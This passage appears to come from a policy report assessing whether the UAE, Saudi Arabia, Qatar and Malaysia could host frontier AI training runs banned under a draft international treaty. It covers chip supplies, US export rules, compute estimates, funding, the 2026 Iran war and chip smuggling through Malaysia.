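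Some of the UAE's new power supply depends on South Korea, which would probably join the agreement. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that South Korea, already a partner in the UAE's nuclear plant, has agreed to help build a power grid for Stargate. If Korean engineers left, the larger plan might slow down, but the existing grid could still power a 10^26 FLOP training run.

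Money is even less of an obstacle. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, closed a $49 billion AI fund in July 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The H100s for a 10^26 run would cost about 2% of that. MGX could not easily spend this fund on a forbidden project, because some of the investors are from North America, Europe and Asia. But the state has other sources of money, including Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund with $385 billion.

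Much of this money is already invested in the companies that an agreement would restrict. Quartz (2026) reports that MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A halt to frontier training could reduce the value of those stakes, which gives Abu Dhabi a reason to oppose an agreement. Hosting forbidden training would do little to restore that value, because these American companies would still be subject to American law.

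### Models trained by Emirati teams

Emirati institutions have trained large models. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so the run used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. The largest model in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion weights and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes almost the same amount of computation.

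The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. K2 Think, a reasoning model that the university released with G42 in 2025, was built on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already done most of the computing. The university trained a later model, K2-V2, from scratch. It has 70 billion weights, and training it on about 12 trillion tokens took roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

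Falcon 180B, Falcon-H1 and K2-V2 were all trained with more compute than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the country already has people who can do a training run the draft would ban. None of these models is close to the 2026 frontier. K2-V2 used about a twentieth of 10^26 FLOP, and a team that has managed thousands of chips may struggle with tens of thousands. The difficulty depends largely on engineers, most of whom the UAE recruits from abroad.

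The government may also be less interested in its own models than the campus suggests. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Gulf officials hoped in 2025 that American chips would let companies such as G42 train frontier models, but most newer deals in the region apply existing technology. The South China Morning Post, however, lists developing and exporting language models as one of the country's two main AI strategies, the other being investment in American companies. It reports that the models are aimed at markets that products such as ChatGPT serve poorly. A model for those markets need not be at the frontier.

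### The July 2026 rule

The American rule that eased export controls on the UAE took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the country out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and into A:5, which includes many American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation in the war with Iran.

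Despite that move, the Federal Register text shows that the rule still requires a special licence for AI chips going to the UAE unless the buyer is on a new list.

| Buyer in the UAE | Chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
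| MGX | No, but the bureau intends to review its applications favourably | – |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they can apply to join the list | – |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 could not buy chips on behalf of an unlisted company. Restrictions on dangerous end uses and users still apply to everyone. For companies that want to join the list, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. (Anthropic is not on it.)

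Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country, while Just Security describes near-unfettered access. Both descriptions are fair because the rule benefits only listed buyers, who can now buy as many chips as they can get and avoid the security conditions that Washington attached to earlier licences. Just Security warned that the change removed limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, but it was writing before the November 2026 rule on remote access.

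G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define a U.S. company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean a company with headquarters in the United States. Emirati officials reportedly went further, promising that Americans would own most of G42. Just Security thinks this would give the U.S. government greater oversight of the company, which is probably the purpose of the deadline.

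In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) relays the report and adds that another option is a new company in the United States. If G42 becomes American, Washington could order it to obey an agreement, and its chips in Abu Dhabi would no longer be clearly under Emirati control. If it stays Emirati and its approval lapses, the rule does not require it to return its chips, but it would need a licence or a new approval to get more.

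The clause on government agencies has attracted less attention but may matter more for a haven. The Ministry of Defence can buy chips for its own use with no end date, and no foreign company would have to operate them. It could therefore legally stockpile chips before an agreement. The US government would probably notice an order large enough for a 10^26 run and could still change the rule, but the agreement's other parties would have to rely on the US to do so.

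### What the UAE conceded over China

G42 made its main concessions on China well before the July rule. In 2024 it removed Huawei equipment from its operations, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. Under the 2025 campus deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). In July 2026, Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia.

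G42 also agreed to let Washington monitor its use of chips. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told Congress that the company would build a "common operating picture", a system to show American officials whether anyone was improperly accessing its clusters. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that two months later, the State Department was still describing G42 and its partners as "exploring" the idea. If it works, the system should make a large forbidden run on G42's chips hard to hide. The host could switch it off, but doing so would alert Washington.

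American suspicion persists. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment, which said G42 had given Huawei technology that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had cut its ties to China.

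The American concessions may not last. According to Just Security, the July decision is vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that members of Congress are also pushing several bills to tighten chip controls, and that the upheaval at Nvidia after its chief executive's fall in November gave them new arguments.

### How far 35,000 chips would go

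In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If the 100,000 chips in the first two Stargate buildings are equivalent to 253,000 H100s, one GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and 35,000 are equivalent to about 89,000.

At 40% of peak speed, they would do about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second:

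- 10^24 FLOP would take about eight hours.
- 10^26 FLOP would take 33 days, or 66 days at 20% of peak.
- 10^27 FLOP would take 11 months, or almost two years at 20%.

A 10^26 project, including experiments and failed runs, would take about five months if the developer needed as much extra computing as MiniMax did, and 11 months if it needed as much as OpenAI did.

These times assume that G42 could use the whole batch as it liked. The authorisation lets G42 buy all 35,000 chips, but G42 may not be the one operating them. G42 (2025) linked the authorisation to Stargate UAE, which it is building "for OpenAI", and if all the chips go there, OpenAI and Oracle will operate them. But G42 also told Semafor that it would serve AI agent developers and customers in energy and health care, so some of the chips may go into a cloud that G42 runs itself.

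A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12,600 GB300s, or 36% of the batch, if it lasted 90 days, and about 4,300 if it lasted nine months. The UAE could therefore host one final training run while operating as little as an eighth of the batch, if those chips were in one well-connected cluster and the developer arrived with its methods worked out.

Later deliveries could be much larger. The 2025 agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). G42 could therefore own 100,000 new chips a year, but others would own most of the chips in the country.

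### The 2026 war

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain, according to Just Security. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

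Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. In April, its armed forces published a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purported to show the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

By September, Emirati officials were revising the campus plan. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with added protection, and the rest to become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, and air defences with interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

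Scattering chips across the UAE would make a single large training run more complicated, though still feasible. Underground halls would be harder for anyone to bomb or watch from space, including parties trying to enforce the agreement, but their power supply and cooling would be hard to hide.

The war also makes building slower and more expensive. A model published by two Just Security writers found that, before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. They estimate that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computers) and war insurance would push returns below American levels. Epoch AI's projection for Stargate is based on pre-war building speeds. A six-month delay would move the full gigawatt to mid-2028, leaving more time to conclude an agreement before most of the chips arrive.

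### Would Abu Dhabi stay outside?

The case for staying outside the agreement is mostly economic. The UAE wants AI to replace some of its oil income, and G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export. If most states stopped frontier training, a country that allowed it could charge developers a great deal for access to its data centres. It might also gain models that parties to the agreement could not legally build, and influence over the states that wanted them.

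But joining the agreement would probably preserve most of the current plan. The campus is supposed to serve users across the region and beyond, and the draft treaty restricts training and research much more than the use of existing models. The UAE would have to accept inspectors at its large clusters. G42 has already accepted a good deal of American monitoring, so this may be easier for the UAE than for states that have never allowed foreign monitoring.

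The UAE could lose its chip deliveries, its American operators and some of its protection against Iran if it stayed outside the agreement. It has over $1 trillion invested in the United States and has pledged $1.4 trillion, so Washington could also freeze Emirati assets. The ambassador said in May 2026 that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. The first chips had just arrived, which gave the ambassador a reason to say so, but the government's spending is consistent with the claim.

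The United States also depends on the UAE. It uses Emirati bases, wants Emirati money and gave the country licence-free chips in July for little visible in return. Abu Dhabi might therefore threaten to stay outside the agreement to win an exemption, such as a higher limit for its own models. That seems more likely than open defiance, at least while Iran can hit Emirati data centres and the United States helps to defend them.

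### What the UAE could train

A 10^24 FLOP training run would be possible under either membership scenario. Two racks of GB300s would be enough, and Emirati teams have already completed larger runs. Once such racks were in the country, suppliers could not realistically prevent the run by cutting the UAE off.

Under membership A, whether the UAE could do a 10^26 FLOP training run depends on the chips already installed there. It probably could if G42 or a government agency was itself operating about 12,600 GB300s before the cut-off, or a third as many if it had nine months for the run. It is unclear whether either had that many in late 2026. If deliveries continue at the planned rate, one or both could easily have them by the end of 2027. For a run of this size, the UAE's reluctance to lose American support is a better safeguard than any shortage of power or money.

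Under membership B, China could supply a 10^26 run even after an American cut-off. But G42 has removed its Huawei equipment, so the UAE would be starting again with unfamiliar machines. Turning to China would also break the UAE's promise to Washington, and Abu Dhabi would have little reason to do so unless it had already lost its American supply.

The UAE could not feasibly do a 10^27 FLOP training run in late 2026, because even all 35,000 authorised chips would need most of a year to complete it at good efficiency. China could not easily make up the shortfall under membership B, because 320,000 H100-equivalents would be almost two-thirds of the better chips Huawei makes in 2026.

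A complete Stargate UAE would change this under both memberships. About a sixth of its projected computing power could perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and the whole site could do it in about two weeks. The government would first have to take the cluster from OpenAI and Oracle and then get it working without them. An agreement that came into force before 2028 could keep most of the cluster's chips from reaching Abu Dhabi.

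## Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's AI plans are on the same scale as the UAE's, but the US has given the kingdom less freedom to buy chips. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched the country's main AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops its own models. Qatar also has money and energy, but a much smaller AI industry.

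### Humain's plans and what is running

Humain wants to have more than 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2034. In September 2026, its goal for 2030 was 1.9 gigawatts (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). By November, it had risen to 3 gigawatts (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*).

IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026) gives an official figure of 467 megawatts for the power drawn by all data centres operating in Saudi Arabia in early 2026, including those for ordinary business computing. It lists more than 60 facilities, so the average site draws under 8 megawatts. The country added about 93 megawatts a year between 2021 and 2025. To have 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030, Humain alone would need to add around 750 megawatts a year from 2027, eight times that rate.

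| Project | Announced size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First AMD cluster | Undisclosed | Running |
| AMD expansion | Up to 250 MW | Due from the second half of 2027 |
| Nvidia expansion | About 27,000 chips, up to 84 MW | First chips due in late 2026, most from mid-2027 |
| xAI data centre | At least 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon "AI zone" | Up to 150,000 chips | Up to 50 MW due by 2028 |
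| Oxagon campus | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction, due in 2028 |
| Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW | Out to tender |

The most widely reported number is the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain said in November 2025 it would buy. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* gives this as a maximum, spread over three years and divided between Saudi Arabia and the United States. If all of the chips were GB300s, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s. Based on the power per chip at Stargate UAE, they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, more than twice what all Saudi data centres together used in early 2026.

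The plan that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, for up to 84 megawatts of AI capacity, covers less than 5% of that number. Deliveries should start with the Blackwell Ultra generation, which includes the GB300, and continue in 2027 with its successor, Vera Rubin, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are divided in proportion to power, about 11,000 remain for everyone else.

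Humain's project with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the one most clearly meant for frontier training. *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* (2025) describes a site of at least 500 megawatts that would support training future versions of Grok, xAI's model. The first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about nine weeks at 40% of peak speed. Nvidia had announced a cluster of the same size six months earlier, as the first phase of Humain's original five-year plan, so this is probably the same order, with xAI since added as the customer.

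Some Humain chips were working by September 2026. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a cluster of AMD MI355X chips with Cisco networking was serving customers, who could rent it for training as well as for running models. The companies did not disclose its size. An MI355X has about the same 16-bit speed as a GB300, so around 13,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, but a first commercial cluster could easily be a tenth of that size.

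Saudi projects have tended to shrink or fall behind schedule as they got closer to construction. In February 2025, the developer DataVolt agreed to build at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, with the first 1.5 gigawatts due by 2028. According to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), the partners now expect 100 megawatts there in 2028. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) set out a plan for up to 150,000 chips. According to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), Amazon has since committed to 50 megawatts by 2028. That would power about 25,000 GB300s.

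The delays come from connecting large new sites to the grid, not from a shortage of electricity. The Saudi grid delivered 160.5 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025, an average of about 37 gigawatts. A 10^26 run on H100s would need 0.1% of that, and a 10^27 run just over 1%. Transformers for a new site take two to four years to arrive, but a haven could avoid much of that wait by taking over connections that already serve a factory or another data centre.

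### Saudi models

Humain's main model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model originally developed by the government's Saudi Data and AI Authority. The agency trained a version with 7 billion weights from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a fifth of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and less than a tenth of the compute used to train the largest Emirati models. Humain released a 34-billion-weight version in 2025. Training a model of that size from scratch on about 5 trillion tokens would exceed the limit.

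Saudi teams know how to train a language model, but they have less experience with large runs than Emirati teams. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 500 times as much computation as training the 7-billion-weight ALLaM did. Humain would probably have to recruit a team from abroad or host a foreign developer that already has one, such as xAI.

### What a run would take from the fund

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has about $900 billion. A GB200 cluster that could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 90 days would cost $5 billion and draw 320 megawatts. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the construction contract for the 100-megawatt Al-Saad site at about $1 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a building for this cluster might cost $3.2 billion. The total of just over $8 billion is less than 1% of the fund.

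However, the fund could not spend most of its $900 billion at short notice, because much of it is in Saudi companies and construction projects such as Neom, the $500 billion development that includes Oxagon. The fund has also told its companies to rely less on state money, according to an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal quoted by Hancock. In response, Humain is preparing to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and is seeking $2.5 billion from investors for new data centres.

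Humain has secured comparatively little money. In November 2026, Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, contributing computing equipment and $2.6 billion in cash this year. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed in the same month to lend up to $667 million. The 10^27 cluster would cost about two and a half times what these two sources provide together.

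Humain already has the means for a 10^26 training run. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the state loans into $293 million for chips, covering about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt. The chip loan alone would buy about 7,000 GB200s, which could finish a 10^26 run in about five months. Preliminary experiments could take another year or more on the same chips.

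The Saudi government could pay for either run if the crown prince made it a priority, but it would have to take money from other projects for the larger one. It could not easily raise the money from outside investors. Few international funds would knowingly finance a project that broke an agreement their own governments had signed, and a New York listing would force Humain to disclose much about its business. For now, the Public Investment Fund and Aramco own all of Humain, so the state can direct it without asking foreign shareholders.

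### American licences and Chinese suppliers

Humain received the same authorisation as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s. But Saudi Arabia has not received the A:5 status that the UAE got in July 2026. Chips sent there still need an export licence, even when the buyer is an American company such as xAI or Amazon. If the 18,000 chips for xAI and the 27,000 in the October plan are separate orders, together they exceed the authorisation by 10,000.

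This makes Saudi Arabia easier to cut off than the UAE. Washington would only have to stop approving licences, whereas for the UAE it would first have to change the July rule. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If Humain gets one, Saudi Arabia could accumulate chips faster, but Washington would probably want more American ownership or oversight of Humain in exchange.

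The Saudi promises about China are narrower than the Emirati ones. In November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI. According to the White House's summary, it gives the kingdom access to American systems while protecting those systems from foreign influence. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has reportedly promised that the company will not buy Huawei equipment, but that promise does not bind the rest of the Saudi state or other Saudi companies.

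Chinese suppliers were in Saudi Arabia before Humain existed. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba has a cloud business there with stc, the state-controlled telecoms company. Aramco said in early 2025 that it was running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its own data centre. None of this amounts to a large training cluster. But Huawei has staff, customers and working data centres in Riyadh, so a Saudi government that turned to China would have a better starting point than Abu Dhabi would.

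### What could keep Riyadh outside

Empty data centres may be the state's strongest reason to stay outside an agreement. It is paying for up to a gigawatt of grid connections before it has customers for most of that capacity. Nexithon Technologies describes a deal with Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, as the first real sign of demand, but the deal covers at most 50 megawatts. Developers that an agreement had shut out elsewhere could use the rest.

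Humain also plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres or set up a workforce in the kingdom. A similar offer of money and chips could attract a start-up whose home government had just banned its main project, and would bring the kingdom engineers it lacks.

However, the kingdom would lose most of the partners its plans depend on. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers. Under membership A, the government would make that outcome more likely. It would also risk losing American arms and protection during the war with Iran.

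China's position would matter more to Riyadh than to Abu Dhabi. China is the largest buyer of Saudi oil and helped broker the kingdom's 2023 rapprochement with Iran, so under membership B the Saudi government would have a powerful partner outside the agreement. It might still join for American protection. Riyadh would have less to lose by staying out, and so be more likely to refuse, if Washington had already stopped approving chip exports or if the UAE had won an exemption that the Saudis could not get.

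### Qatar

Qatar has the money for either run. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has more than $500 billion and bought a stake in Anthropic in 2025. That December, the fund's new AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Qatar is also one of the three largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, so it could easily find fuel for a data centre.

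Qatar has no announced cluster comparable to Stargate UAE or the xAI site. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares national AI policies and finds that Qatar's concentrate on data. American chips for Qatar need a licence, as they do for Saudi Arabia. Qatar also hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the Middle East, and its gas tankers must pass Iran to leave the Gulf, so its government would be unlikely to defy the United States over AI.

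Qatar is a weaker candidate than the UAE, with similar wealth and a similar need for American protection but fewer chips and less experience. It could matter more as an investor, because its sovereign wealth fund could pay for a forbidden project in another country without any chips reaching Qatar. The fund's large holdings in the West would, however, be exposed to sanctions.

### What they could train

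Saudi Arabia could do a 10^24 run under either membership, since about 130 chips of the kind already running there would be enough. Qatar could probably do one too. It would need only two racks of current Nvidia chips, which a government could obtain before a cut-off or smuggle in afterwards.

Saudi Arabia probably could not do a 10^26 run under membership A in late 2026, unless the AMD cluster is much larger than a typical first phase. It should be able to in the second half of 2027 if the Nvidia chips arrive on time. About 11,000 of those chips are not for the American customer. They could complete the run in about 100 days, and Humain may well operate them itself. Under membership B, Huawei could supply the chips instead, but the problems with its software would probably make the run take longer to prepare. Qatar could not do a 10^26 run under membership A without a large purchase before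 the cut-off. Under membership B, it would have to persuade China to supply it ahead of bigger customers.

Neither state could do a 10^27 run in 2026 or most of 2027. The earliest Saudi opportunity is the 250-megawatt AMD expansion. At Stargate UAE's power per chip, it would hold the equivalent of about 125,000 GB300s, almost exactly the number needed for a 90-day run. If it opens in full and on time, which few Saudi projects have done, Saudi Arabia could have the hardware in 2028. Under membership A, a cut-off before then would prevent this. Under membership B, China could not spare enough chips to replace that hardware until its own production had grown several-fold.

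## Malaysia and its neighbours

Malaysia has no frontier AI developer, but it has more data centre capacity planned than any other country in South-east Asia. Chinese customers use about half of the capacity already running. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent there, and within a week Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipments. Malaysia therefore offers some evidence on whether a host can serve foreign developers, and on how fast suppliers can cut it off.

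### Why the data centres went to Johor

Johor is the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, which used to be the region's main data centre hub. A decade of building strained Singapore's land, water and electricity, and its government allowed no new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Johor gained about $35 billion of investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The investors include Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba.

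Johor also had cheaper power than Singapore. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) gives 2025 industrial prices of $0.06 to $0.09 per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia and $0.21 to $0.24 in Singapore. At those prices, the electricity for a 90-day training run at 45 megawatts would cost $6–9 million in Malaysia and $20–23 million in Singapore. Both are small next to chips worth up to $1 billion. Cheap power helps to explain why the data centre industry settled in Johor, but it would have little effect on where a single forbidden run took place.

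Johor now faces some of the same problems as Singapore. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre, about the size a 10^26 FLOP run needs, can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200 households. In late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive types of data centre, and new projects must show where their electricity will come from. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres could take about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035 (Hsiao 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). These constraints could slow the larger plans, but would not slow an individual training run in an existing data centre.

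### Who owns and uses the capacity

Estimates of Malaysia's capacity were made on different dates and with different ways of counting projects. The national figure below is from Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The property consultancy JLL, quoted by AsiaOne, expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7 gigawatts if companies build everything they have planned, which implies that about 0.9 gigawatts is running now. The other two figures are from Stan.

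| | Capacity | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, running | 1.4 GW | November 2026 |
| Johor, running | About 0.9 GW | July 2026 |
| Johor, under construction | About 0.7 GW | November 2025 |
| Johor, planned or announced | 3.3 GW | November 2025 |
| Johor, if everything is built | 7 GW | July 2026 |

*Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that capacity in the whole country is expected to nearly quadruple. That would be under 6 gigawatts, less than JLL's figure for Johor alone.

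None of these figures separates AI chips from ordinary business computing. If AI chips used a tenth of the 1.4 gigawatts, Malaysia would have the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, three times what a 10^26 run needs.

It is also hard to say who uses the computers, because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their customers. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the capacity, or 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. American cloud companies share the other half with everyone else, so they probably use less than Chinese customers do.

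| Company | Home or main backer | Role in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft | United States | Cloud companies that invested in Johor |
| Equinix | United States | Data centre operator |
| Bridge Data Centres | Bain Capital, an American investor | Data centre operator in Johor |
| Tencent, Alibaba | China | Cloud companies that invested in Johor |
| ZDATA | China | Data centre operator in Johor |
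| DayOne | Singapore | Developer in Johor |
| NTT | Japan | Data centre operator in Johor |
| YTL | Malaysia | Data centre owner and Nvidia cloud partner |

The building, the chips and the computing job can each belong to a different company. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has a Malaysian subsidiary that rents space in other companies' data centres, and American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China. A cut-off could be imposed through the data centre's owner, the chips' owner or the customer, and each might be subject to a different government.

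### Chinese companies training in Malaysia

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company had trained AI models in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, four of its employees flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of 80 terabytes. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

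The drives held 4.8 petabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit connection would take about six weeks, so it made sense to carry it. A finished model is much smaller. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would easily fit on one of those drives. A developer could therefore carry its model out of a haven in a suitcase, even if the host had cut the data centre's internet connection.

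Malaysia supplied the building, the power and the rented chips in this case, while the engineers and the data came from China. A host evidently does not need its own frontier developer. It is unclear whether anyone has used such an arrangement for a run near 10^26 FLOP, but Chinese companies have used it more than once. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, treats training in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand as an established practice.

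Before November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. A partner with 70,000 H100s could stay within that limit and still rent a Chinese customer enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### Chips that went on to China

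Other chips apparently left Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-east Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. That would buy roughly 150,000 H100s. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

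Customs records also point to smuggling. Juniewicz's study for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smugglers could produce such a gap by lying to Malaysian customs and telling the truth to Chinese customs. They had good reason to lie only to Malaysian customs, because Malaysia was under pressure to help enforce the American controls they were evading.

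In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted a shipment that fits this pattern. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers in transit between two Asian countries, declared as electric components. At $31,000 per H100, $12.2 million would buy about 400 chips, slightly more than a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP needs.

But two countries' trade figures rarely match, even when nobody is lying. Importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where the goods are going next. China might therefore count a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as Malaysian, while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, though that would explain only a few per cent. The totals also can't show how many of the servers held restricted AI chips.

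If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled H100s at the same price, it would represent about 100,000 chips, a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China. The documented cases are far smaller. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. The trade gap is reasonable evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but $3 billion is closer to an upper limit for this route than to a measurement. The gap would not include chips that smugglers disguised on both sides of the trade.

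Malaysia could therefore weaken an agreement even as a party to it. A haven elsewhere could buy chips through Malaysian companies if Malaysian customs officers missed most of the chips leaving the country.

### Malaysia's own rules

Malaysia has tightened its rules on AI chips mainly in response to American pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the trade minister said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he set up a task force with the digital minister. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, though it still doesn't require a licence to bring them in.

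These rules do not cover how the chips are used while they are in Malaysia, which the parties to an agreement on training would need to know. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) argued that Malaysia would probably have to extend its Strategic Trade Act, or pass a new law, to cover AI training on servers and the rental of powerful computers. Data centre operators would then have to verify who their clients were. Such a law would meet much of what the draft treaty requires of its parties. Without one, the government might not know about a forbidden training run.

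### The November 2026 rule

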